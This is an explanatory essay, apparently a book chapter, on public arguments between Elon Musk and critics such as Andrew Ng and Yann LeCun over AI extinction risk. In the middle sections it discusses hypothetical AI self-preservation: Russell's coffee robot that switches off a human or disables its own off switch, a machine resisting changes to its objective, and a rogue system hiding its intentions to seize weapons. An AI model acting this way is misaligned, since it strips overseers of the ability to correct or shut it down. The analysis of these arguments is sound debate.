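Etzioni called Musk's "obsession" with AI as an existential threat a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, made a similar complaint in May 2020. In a post that The Next Web reproduced, he wrote that AI carries many risks, but that Musk distracts people from real issues such as fairness by talking about "machines taking over". A fair program for deciding who gets a loan, for example, would not mark applicants down for their race.

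The distraction argument is strongest when applied to a specific audience, such as the governors Musk spoke to. US states license drivers, run police forces and pay unemployment benefits, so governors could do something about unsafe cars, biased police software and lost jobs, but they had little power over research on superintelligence. If they left the meeting thinking mainly about killer machines, Musk had drawn some of their attention away from problems they could act on. He did raise job losses, but ranked them below the threat to civilization.

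The distraction argument, as a general claim, needs evidence that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and the critics of 2017 and 2020 gave none. They might have been right, since legislators have limited time, but a frightening story about AI can also make people curious about AI in general. Musk first asked the governors for "insight" into the state of research, which would also make an agency better at spotting a biased loan program.

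Some researchers have worked on both problems. *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the example of Sam Bowman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, has done research to detect and reduce algorithmic bias, and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference. Lawmakers have also combined the two. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that a single recital of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and accidents in critical sectors together with loss of control over AI. These two examples show that the concerns are compatible, but not how much time anyone spent on each, which is what the distraction argument is about.

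### "No idea what he is talking about"

Pesenti made his better-known remark, that Musk had no idea what he was talking about on AI, in response to a CNBC report on Musk's standing among AI researchers. *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* (Smith, 2020) quoted several of the people who had spoken to CNBC anonymously. An executive at an AI company said that a large proportion of the community considered Musk "a negative distraction" who swung between worrying about AI and hyping AGI, and whose loose remarks misled the public about the technology's maturity. The executive wanted anonymity because the company might do work for one of Musk's businesses. A researcher at a British university said Musk made up "such nonsense" but also delivered extraordinary things, which left the researcher wondering whether Musk knew what he was doing.

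Pesenti put his own name to the criticism and said that many others in the field would gladly do the same. Musk answered "Facebook sucks" the next day without defending his knowledge of AI, and it is hard to read that reply as anything except a refusal to argue. Yann LeCun then pointed out that Tesla's engineers relied on PyTorch, free machine learning software developed mostly at Facebook's laboratory. Outsiders could learn little from the exchange, because a handful of unnamed people cannot establish what a whole field thinks, and Pesenti worked for a company whose founder had quarreled with Musk three years earlier.

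In 2017 Musk told the governors that they should be extremely afraid, and he gave his access to cutting-edge AI as a reason to believe him. His knowledge therefore mattered more than it would have if his argument had rested only on premises that anyone could examine. Kambhampati rejected the idea that running Tesla and the brain-implant company Neuralink gave Musk firsthand knowledge of a coming takeover, which was a fair reply to an appeal to authority. Brooks went further at MIT, saying that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", whereas roboticists know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product.

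Brooks's experience was good evidence of how slowly robots were improving, but weaker evidence of what would happen if researchers eventually succeeded, because nobody had any experience of that. His generalization was also wrong about the worry's history. Russell, who works in AI himself, pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns, and that nobody could plausibly call them unqualified. Musk may have exaggerated what he learned from such people, but he got the idea from Demis Hassabis, who ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

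### Musk's answer to Steven Pinker

Musk had given a proper answer to a critic in February 2018, when the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questioned his sincerity on a Wired podcast. Pinker said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". Musk was not worried, Pinker observed, about his cars deciding to drive across sidewalks and mow people down. Schilling (2018), in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, recounted that Pinker also thought the fear of AI was as overblown as the predictions about the Y2K bug, which was supposed to cripple computers on January 1, 2000.

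On February 27 Musk replied on Twitter that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI. He wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". (A utility function is a mathematical score of outcomes that the system tries to maximize.) Morris (2018) sided with Musk in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*, arguing that even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing like a mind that could decide to marginalize or hurt people.

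Musk was right that a self-driving car is not the kind of machine he had warned about. But the two properties he named do not distinguish the two kinds of machine very well. A chess program with a million times more computing power would still only play chess. Musk also could not have known how much computing power AGI "literally" has, because no AGI existed in 2018.

Musk's phrase about an open-ended utility function is more accurate but still misleading. In the scenarios that worry Russell, the goal can be as narrow as making paper clips. The danger comes from the range of means a system can find and use. A car with the goal of reaching an address can only steer, brake and accelerate. A far more capable system with the same goal, and access to money and the internet, could clear the road by having the police close it. If Musk had given that example, he would have explained both how such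 a system differs from a car and why a harmless-sounding goal is no protection.

Pinker's charge of inconsistency would have been harder to answer if he had aimed it at OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded to build general AI. Even then, it would have been a criticism of Musk's conduct rather than his claim, since a person can describe a danger correctly while contributing to it. The Y2K comparison could also support taking warnings seriously. Programmers spent years repairing old software before the date arrived, so the lack of major failures may show that the warnings worked.

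Pinker had a more serious argument, which Russell quoted the following year, that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of AI. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things might fail and then find ways to prevent it. On that view, Musk was doing part of the job that Pinker was counting on others to do, even if he did it badly.

### Who gains from fear of extinction

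By 2023 critics could no longer say that only outsiders feared AI. In late May the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng compared these fears with those raised earlier by Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and acknowledged that they now had support from scientists he respected. He still could not see how AI would cause extinction, so he promised to ask people who thought it could.

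In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (October 2023), Ng reported that some people he had heard from feared a malicious person would use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared that AI would wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they came down to the claim that such things could happen. He wrote that he couldn't disprove this, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to come and destroy the planet.

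A lack of detail is weaker evidence of safety than Ng supposed, though it is reasonable to ask for specifics, and people who predict extinction have often offered few. An amateur playing Go against AlphaGo can be sure of losing without knowing a single move in advance. This comparison assumes a machine that is far more capable than people and works against their interests, and Ng needed to dispute those assumptions. Russell had at least given a reason for the second assumption.

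Later that month, Ng questioned the motives of some of the people making these arguments. He told The Australian Financial Review that certain large technology companies did not want to compete with open source AI and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In a passage that Business Insider quoted, he said the fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". He had licensing in mind. If a government requires a license to build AI, a rich company can pay lawyers to get one, while a small company or a group of volunteers may have to give up. Ng named nobody, but Business Insider listed Musk among the people who had pushed warnings of extinction.

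Musk replied on October 31 that the risk came from giant computing clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Hinton said Ng was alleging a conspiracy by big technology companies, and countered that he himself had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

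Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but he refuted a broader claim than the one Ng had made. Ng had accused companies and their lobbyists, and had written the same month that he did not doubt the sincerity of many who shared the worry.

Musk's answer partly met Ng's concern about the policy, since a rule that covers only enormous clusters leaves small companies free to train their own models. But many small companies build on open models that much larger firms have trained and given away, so a rule that discouraged those firms from releasing their models could still hurt small companies. Commercial advantage may explain some of Musk's later statements, but it does not explain his early warnings well, because he had been giving them since 2014, before he had an AI company to protect. Even in 2023, his company xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up with established laboratories.

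Ng also objected to rules based on the size of AI models. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that regulating large models made as little sense as regulating high-horsepower motors. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* explains that a 100-horsepower motor and a 2-horsepower motor can each go into a dangerous medical device or a weapon, so governments regulate the devices and weapons rather than the motors. Ng argued that they should likewise regulate applications of AI, with stricter rules for applications that reach more people.

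Ng's comparison of AI to a motor works well for loans, medical devices and social media, where the harm depends on the use. It does not work for the danger Musk described, because it assumes that AI, like a motor, does nothing until someone builds it into a product. Musk feared a system that might act on its own before then.

### One chance in ten million

In the same statement, Ng gave a numerical estimate of the danger, which few of Musk's critics had done. He split one scenario for extinction within the next 100 years into three steps and estimated the probability of each.

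1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to detect it or to act against it. He put this at less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for instance by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. He put this also at less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

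If Ng was right, his opposition to broad regulation follows easily. With about 8 billion people alive, a chance of 1 in 10 million amounts to 800 deaths on average over a century, and almost any delay to medicine or safer cars would lead to more deaths than that. But the result depends heavily on the chances assigned to the three steps. Chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, which have no firmer basis than Ng's, give a combined chance of 1 in 200, or 40 million deaths on average.

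His estimates may also have been too low. He justified the first by citing the good behavior of "today's advanced AI systems", although it was supposed to cover a hundred years of new ones. The steps are also connected. A system clever enough to gain control of nuclear weapons would probably be good at hiding its intentions, so if the third step is likely, the second is too. Multiplying the estimates is still correct if each one is made assuming the earlier steps have happened, but it is easy to forget this and estimate each step as if the others had not happened.

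Estimates on Musk's side were no better founded. Smith quoted him as giving a "five to 10 percent chance of success" in making AI safe. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That is at least a million times Ng's estimate, over a period one-tenth as long. When informed people disagree this widely, their estimates mostly reflect how plausible each finds the scenario.

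To narrow the gap, Ng sensibly asked the senators in 2023 to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to list concrete scenarios for AI disasters, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their likelihood. He expected the work to show that most of the fear was unfounded, but asking for it was a change from 2015, when he had not known how anyone could work productively on the danger.

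### Ng in 2025 and 2026

Ng continued to attack the motives behind extinction warnings, though he sometimes had misgivings about it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he listed what people could gain from fear: attention, investment, and the chance to pose as a savior. He then conceded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about the effects of policies. He did not always keep to this in his next letters. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, he blamed leading AI companies for frightening the public by comparing their technology to nuclear weapons. Musk had made that comparison in 2014, when he had no AI company.

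In November 2025 Ng spoke to an 18-year-old who feared that AI would soon leave him no meaningful work. Ng told him there would be plenty for decades. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but deeply disagreed with them. He aimed his criticism at organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI.

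Ng has changed his mind about another danger, job losses. In 2015 he said the bigger worry was that intelligent machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had. By August 2026 he was dismissing talk of a "job apocalypse", arguing that AI can do perhaps 30–40% of many jobs and makes the rest of the work more valuable, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). This complicates Ng's version of the distraction argument, because lost jobs had been his main example of what people should worry about instead.

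Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post reached 150 million views. Nine days later, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was promoting them for publicity and to influence regulation, as it had earlier in the AI boom. Constantin, whose outlet had looked into the wave of similar posts that followed Coxon's, found that people were imitating one another and saw no sign of coordination. Coxon's resignation also fits poorly with Ng's claim about the industry's motives, since he quit his job to accuse his employer.

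Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made Ng's accusation more bluntly a few days later. He put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, called AI leaders "irresponsible" for frightening the public, and said they must have ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so Huang had an obvious interest in nobody slowing down. Ng runs several AI businesses himself, so if commercial interest discredits warnings about AI, it discredits his and Huang's reassurances just as much.

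Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, revived the distraction argument in the same month without questioning anyone's sincerity. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that the constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued the resignation post for revealing what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

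Ng's estimate of the time remaining has probably shortened. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, although he was talking about AI that turns evil, which might come long after AGI or never. In early 2026 he put AGI decades away, according to Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*. In August he defined AGI as AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, and named things AI still could not do, such as writing a doctoral thesis or learning to drive in an unfamiliar place after a few minutes' practice. Still, Russell's point about his imaginary asteroid was that nobody would wait to act, even with fifty years left.

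## Yann LeCun's long argument with Musk

Like Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun thinks people should not worry about a machine takeover, but for a different reason. Ng doubted that anyone could do useful work on such a remote danger. LeCun said in a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, and he believes competent engineers will make it safe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini observed that by October 2026 he was the only one of the three not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

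### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and said it does not supply the goal. Humans want to survive because natural selection favored ancestors who did, they wrote, but AI systems have no such history and will have whatever goals people give them. They gave the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

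This is a good argument against the machines of science fiction, which hate people or crave power, but it does not address the AI in Musk's hedge fund example, which starts a war without any wish for power. LeCun also cited orangutans as clever animals that do not dominate others. But people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, and doing so required no wish to dominate orangutans.

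Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had answered Ng, made the main reply in a public discussion of the article, reprinted in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.) Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the robot's best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody has given it any hatred or survival instinct.

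Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off first. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button. A machine that only maximizes points will press the button, even for such a small gain.

LeCun said that he understood this perfectly well and gave five reasons why it did not matter.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, and its owner can turn it off.
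2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
3. Competent builders would include a way to add new safeguards when the machine misbehaved in a way they had not foreseen.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralize the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

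His second reason works in Russell's example. If the robot loses half a point for switching off a human, it can expect only 0.5 points from pressing the button, so it leaves the human alone. But the robot might then disable its own off switch, which hurts nobody and brings the expected score back to 1. In the discussion, Zador suggested something similar, a force field around the switch, to show that a powerful robot would have better options than killing people. Russell replied that he also wanted to prevent robots that nobody can switch off. The builders would need another safeguard for that, and Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to list individually.

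LeCun's other reasons vary in strength. The first applies only to tasks that end, and another participant, Elliot Olds, had already raised the open-ended task of making as much money as possible in the stock market. The third is the most important, because it would allow people to correct mistakes they had not foreseen. But a machine that maximizes its present objective has a reason to stop anyone from changing it, just as the coffee robot has a reason to protect itself from the off switch. The fifth is a strong claim that has never been tested, and the second machine would need a safe objective too. LeCun answered that such machines would resemble police, with authority over AI systems but not people.

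Zador also objected that killing people would be risky for a robot because they would fight back. That risk would deter a robot that might lose but not one that was confident of winning, so this part of the argument depends on how capable the robot is.

### Mistakes that people survive

LeCun compared a superintelligence without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He cited his employer, Facebook, as an example of how quickly people can correct a bad objective. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

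Russell said this supported his argument. Facebook's software was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun could fairly answer that Facebook had noticed and changed the objective. The company could do so because the software did not resist and people were still there to complain.

LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that mistakes would happen, "as with any new technology". He noted that early jetliners had lost their wings. His main disagreement with Musk was over this comparison. Musk had told the governors that AI, unlike airplanes, could cause a disaster that left nobody to learn from it, while LeCun thought AI would go wrong in the way airplanes do. He did not believe anyone could build an existential threat by accident, and wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly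 designed as such".

Bengio, who moderated the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. The figure was Bengio's guess at their attitude, and nobody had calculated a probability. The AI safety researcher TurnTrout later criticized both sides, arguing that they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the objectives a machine might have, or how likely a machine is to learn to seek power. Russell had shown that seeking power can be the best strategy in one simple case, and LeCun had shown that a builder who foresees that case can prevent it, but neither result gives the probability for a machine that someone might actually build.

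### Safety as part of the design

In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) later described the kind of machine he has in mind, which he called objective-driven AI. It has a world model, software that predicts the results of a given series of actions. The machine scores each predicted result by how far it falls short of the task and how badly it breaks the "guardrail" objectives, which are permanent and meant to ensure safety. It then chooses the actions with the lowest total score.

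A household robot carrying a pot of boiling water to the table might have a ten-second route that passes a child and a twenty-second route that avoids the child. If the robot gets a penalty of one point per second, and a guardrail adds 1,000 points for bringing hot water near a person, the short route totals 1,010 points and the long one 20. The robot takes the long route because it always chooses the option with the lowest penalty, so no one has to train it specifically on children and boiling water.

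Chatbot makers, by contrast, train their systems on text and then adjust them with further training until they usually refuse dangerous requests. LeCun told an audience in Paris that he wanted systems that were safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. This is a serious proposal, and it addresses a real weakness of chatbots. It also means that when he said confidently in 2019 that it would be easy to change a machine's objectives directly, he was talking about machines that did not yet exist.

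The proposed guardrails leave a gap because "near a person" is easy to measure, but most of what people care about is not. The same robot could obey its guardrail and still leave the stove on. A guardrail also relies on predictions, so it does nothing if the world model fails to predict that the child will run into the other room. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a detailed reply to the 2022 paper in which LeCun laid out the design, calls that problem important and open to progress, and criticizes the paper for giving the machine's motives only cursory treatment.

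Russell's coffee robot predicts the results of its actions and picks the actions that score best. LeCun's design does the same, so Russell's argument applies more directly to the machine LeCun wants to build than to the chatbots he wants to replace.

### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun has also argued for years that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence. "AI sucks," he told an audience in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said systems that manipulate language well fool people into thinking they are smart.

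One of his mathematical arguments starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin's notes on the MIT talk, gives the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the probability that each token is wrong. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

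The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Neither is true of current models, which can reread their work, test code and go back when something fails. A mathematical proof is the worst case for a model that cannot correct mistakes, because a single bad step can ruin it, yet LeCun told CNBC in June 2026 that language models are useful for mathematics. His complaint that language models use the same amount of computing on every answer is also out of date, because many now work much longer on difficult problems than on easy ones.

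His argument about the physical world has held up better. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligence cannot appear "without some grounding in some reality", and he compared the text that models learn from with what a small child sees. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks his figure for the child. A child who is awake 16 hours a day for four years and takes in 20 million bytes per second through the eyes receives about 1.7 quadrillion bytes, although the useful information is probably a small fraction of that.

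In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objects to LeCun that language is already compressed, so it may hold enough knowledge about the world for a machine to work out the rest. Children born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the number of bytes matters less than LeCun's comparison implies. Still, a person can learn to drive in hours, which is hard to explain if text is all that intelligence needs.

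If LeCun is right about language models, human-level AI will come from some other design, and he is trying to build it. That AI might still be unsafe, so his case against Musk's fear depends much more on the guardrails than on the limits of chatbots.

### The quarrel of May 2024

LeCun and Musk discussed almost none of this when they argued on X, Musk's social network, formerly called Twitter. They had already clashed there in March 2024 over Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Lacort reports in *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* that LeCun answered that if Musk were right, AI systems could already learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can.

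The longer quarrel began on Monday, May 27, the Memorial Day holiday in the United States. VentureBeat dates the start to Sunday, May 26, but the posts that Gizmodo embedded carry Monday's date. xAI had just announced that it had raised $6 billion, and Musk invited people to apply for jobs there if they believed in its mission of "understanding the universe". HR Grapevine's *Meta's AI Chief publicly mocks Musk's xAI recruitment drive* (2024) prints LeCun's reply in full. He told people to join xAI if they could stand a boss who made three kinds of claims:

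- that what they were working on would be solved next year ("no pressure")
- that it would kill everyone and had to be stopped or paused ("yay, vacation for 6 months!")
- that he wanted a rigorous pursuit of the truth, while he spread "crazy-ass conspiracy theories" on his own network.

LeCun's joke about a vacation referred to the pause letter, which Musk had signed shortly before he started xAI. LeCun had found a real inconsistency in Musk's conduct, but he gave no reason to think the danger was imaginary.

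A user who admired LeCun's work then asked why he did not start his own company instead of staying at Meta and telling others they were wrong. LeCun answered that he was a scientist, "not a business or product person", and Musk remarked that LeCun was "just following orders". *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist barges Elon Musk’s xAI job posting on X* (2024), an article on the pro-Musk site Tesla Oracle, took this to mean orders from Mark Zuckerberg and suggested that LeCun was afraid of losing engineers to xAI. Meta and xAI were competing for the same people.

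LeCun told Musk that he did not seem to understand how research works. Musk asked what "science" he had done in the past five years, and LeCun cited more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. "That's nothing, you're going soft," Musk wrote. "Try harder!" Eighty papers is about one every eleven days. A scientist can reach that rate only by sharing the work with a large laboratory. The count answered Musk's question by showing that LeCun was still active in research, but it is little evidence of how much the papers mattered.

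### Science, secrecy and Tesla's cameras

The two men then argued about whether research has to be public to count as science. LeCun wrote that research must be "correct and reproducible", as a reader of Marcus quoted him, and that it must be published. He said technological marvels "don't just pop out of the vacuum" but depend on years of research that scientists share in papers. Musk did not accept that publishing was so important.

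LeCun gave the example of convolutional neural networks, which pass the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image so that they can recognize a wheel or a face wherever it appears. He co-wrote a paper introducing them in 1989, while at Bell Labs, and he now said that every driver assistance system used them. Musk answered that Tesla did not use them much anymore. LeCun wrote that he was curious how Tesla's cars could interpret camera images in real time without them.

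Musk was in a position to know, and LeCun took a risk by making a claim about "every single" system when he had not seen Tesla's software. But outsiders could not check who was right because Tesla had not published the details. LeCun could have used the dispute as an argument for openness. Even if Tesla had entirely replaced the method, he would have been right that the company had benefited from research that others had given away.

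Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, said he would choose LeCun over Musk "every single day of the week". LeCun later called the exchange "holiday fun". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) called it rather childish for two such gifted men.

### What LeCun admired and what he disliked

On Sunday, June 2, LeCun posted a longer and calmer account of his opinion of Musk. He liked Musk's cars (he owned two), rockets, solar energy systems and satellite network. According to Entireweb, he also liked Musk's positions on open source and patents. xAI had publicly released the model behind its chatbot Grok that March, so the two men disagreed more about publishing research papers than about releasing finished models.

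LeCun then criticized secrecy, saying it slowed progress and discouraged talented people from joining. He also objected to Musk's political opinions and conspiracy theories, and accused him of making "blatantly false predictions" to the public, citing AGI next year, a million robotaxis by 2020, and "AGI will kill us all, lets pause".

Shibu (2024), in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, compared these with Musk's statements. Musk had predicted in April that AGI would arrive "probably next year, within two years". In 2019 he had promised a million robotaxis by 2020, and four years after that deadline Tesla had not delivered one. But Musk had told an AI safety summit in November 2023 that there was "some chance, above zero" of extinction. This is a much weaker claim than the one LeCun attributed to him, and a failed forecast about cars cannot show that it is false.

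In his list, LeCun put extinction beside robotaxis because he regarded both as hype. Anyone who says that AI will soon kill everyone is also saying that it will soon be enormously powerful. Musk had given LeCun good reason to distrust his predictions about dates, but Musk's argument for early oversight does not depend on a date, and LeCun did not address it.

The quarrel continued on June 3, when Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, testified to Congress about the Covid-19 pandemic. Musk, who had called for Fauci's prosecution, asked why Democrats loved him. Musk also unfollowed LeCun, who guessed that his own defense of Fauci was the cause. LeCun then brought up Musk's record as an author, according to Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024). Google Scholar listed one technical paper by Musk, from 2019, on brain implants, with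 Musk as the lead author and his company, "Neuralink", as the second. LeCun said he was sure that the scientists grouped under the company's name were "super happy about that". Musk wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

| Subject | LeCun's complaint | Musk's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Musk says AI will kill everyone and asks for a pause | None | HR Grapevine, Shibu |
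| Hype | Musk makes false predictions about AGI and robotaxis | A meme parodying LeCun's posts | Shibu |
| Openness | Secrecy slows progress, and science requires publication | Publication is not so important; Tesla has largely moved on from convolutional networks | VentureBeat |
| Politics | Musk spreads conspiracy theories and wants Fauci jailed | Asks why Democrats love Fauci; unfollows LeCun | Newsio |
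| Treatment of scientists | Musk takes credit for the work of others | LeCun is "going soft" and "out of touch" | Gizmodo, Newsio |

AI danger came up twice in a week of argument, both times as one item in a list of Musk's faults. The two men said more about Tesla's cameras than about whether people could control a superintelligence. Neither gave reasons for his view of the danger, though LeCun had explained his in talks and Musk had explained his to the governors. Around that time LeCun wrote, in a separate post that was not a reply to Musk, that it was "way too early" to regulate AI to prevent existential risks.

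### A draw, by Marcus's count

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried to stay out of the argument, then scored it. He gave LeCun a point for saying that Musk was damaging his legacy with his politics, conspiracy theories and hype. He took the point back for pettiness because LeCun had raised the prospect of dying "bitter and forgotten", which Marcus thought absurd for someone who had built electric cars and reusable rockets. He "charitably" gave LeCun another point for hinting that AGI would need more science, and gave Musk one for rejecting the idea that unpublished work cannot be science. The final score was 1–1, though Marcus added that LeCun should lose another point for starting the argument.

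Marcus was right about publication, because plenty of sound research happens inside companies and plenty of published research is poor. Musk would have found it harder to answer a narrower claim from LeCun, that other people cannot rely on a result until they can test it. Marcus awarded no points for arguments about danger, presumably because there were none. He did remark that LeCun often said things that were hard to explain except by his being a scientist on Meta's payroll.

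### After Meta

LeCun's later career offers a partial test of that suspicion and of Musk's jibe about following orders. His opinion of extinction warnings did not soften after he left Meta for AMI Labs, which builds world models, so he probably had not held it merely to please his employer.

LeCun still has a commercial interest, but a different one. Constantin pointed out that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is betting against the approach of the laboratories he criticizes. The company stands to gain if language models turn out to be a dead end.

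On June 18, 2026, CNBC published an interview in which LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure, frankly". He said that its founding team had left or been fired, and that Musk would find it very hard to hire top researchers because he had not treated the previous team well. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’*, linked this to their 2024 quarrel, when LeCun had asked who could stand such a boss. Fortune (2026) reported that all 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had gone by May 2026. Their departures are consistent with LeCun's explanation but don't prove it, since they have said little about why they left. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called xAI's work on AI models a "complete train wreck" that same month, and attributed the description to Musk.

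LeCun also said that Musk rented out xAI's data centers because he had no other way to recover their cost. This claim is damaging to xAI's models but less so to its business, since Google and Anthropic were already among the customers, according to 卜 (Bu)'s Chinese account of the interview, *“AI教父”最新警告*. LeCun thought the whole industry was in trouble because investors were paying for much of what customers used. He expected a "big bubble explosion" unless the laboratories raised their prices or cut their costs.

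According to Bu, LeCun conceded that language models are useful for programming and mathematics, but said AI agents would not be general and reliable until they were based on world models. His complaints about Musk this time did not include extinction.

### Amodei instead of Musk

LeCun's contempt for talk of doom predates his public fight over xAI and extends beyond Musk. In June 2023 he called people who feared extinction "preposterous", as Kahn (2023) reported from Paris in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. In the October 2026 interview with Forlini, he said of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "I think he's completely deluded," and later called him "crazy".

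LeCun also objected to Amodei's warnings about AI, although his main complaints about Musk did not apply to Amodei. He did not accuse Amodei of spreading conspiracy theories or driving away his staff, and in June he had named Anthropic as one of the companies that xAI could not compete with. But he told Forlini that when Amodei and Sam Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a public that is now terrified. He had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents of AI agents escaping control, which he blamed on bad engineering.

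LeCun attributed Amodei's fear of AI to his social circle. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members focus on the risks of AI. LeCun called it "super toxic" and said that its followers inside AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large funder associated with the movement. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, according to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). Even if he were one, his relatives and friends might explain why he believes in the danger, but they have no bearing on whether it exists. LeCun made a much better case in 2019, when he answered Russell's argument without bringing up Russell's social circle.

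LeCun has also turned against warnings about jobs. In 2019 he and Zador argued that talk of killer robots was distracting people from real risks, including economic disruption, and cited a prediction that AI might eventually displace 47% of US jobs. In May 2026 he rejected the idea of an AI job apocalypse and told Fortune (2026) that AI was "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient", no different in kind from earlier technologies. That reasonably describes a chatbot, but it fits badly with his hope of building machines as intelligent as people, since no earlier tool could do everything its user could.

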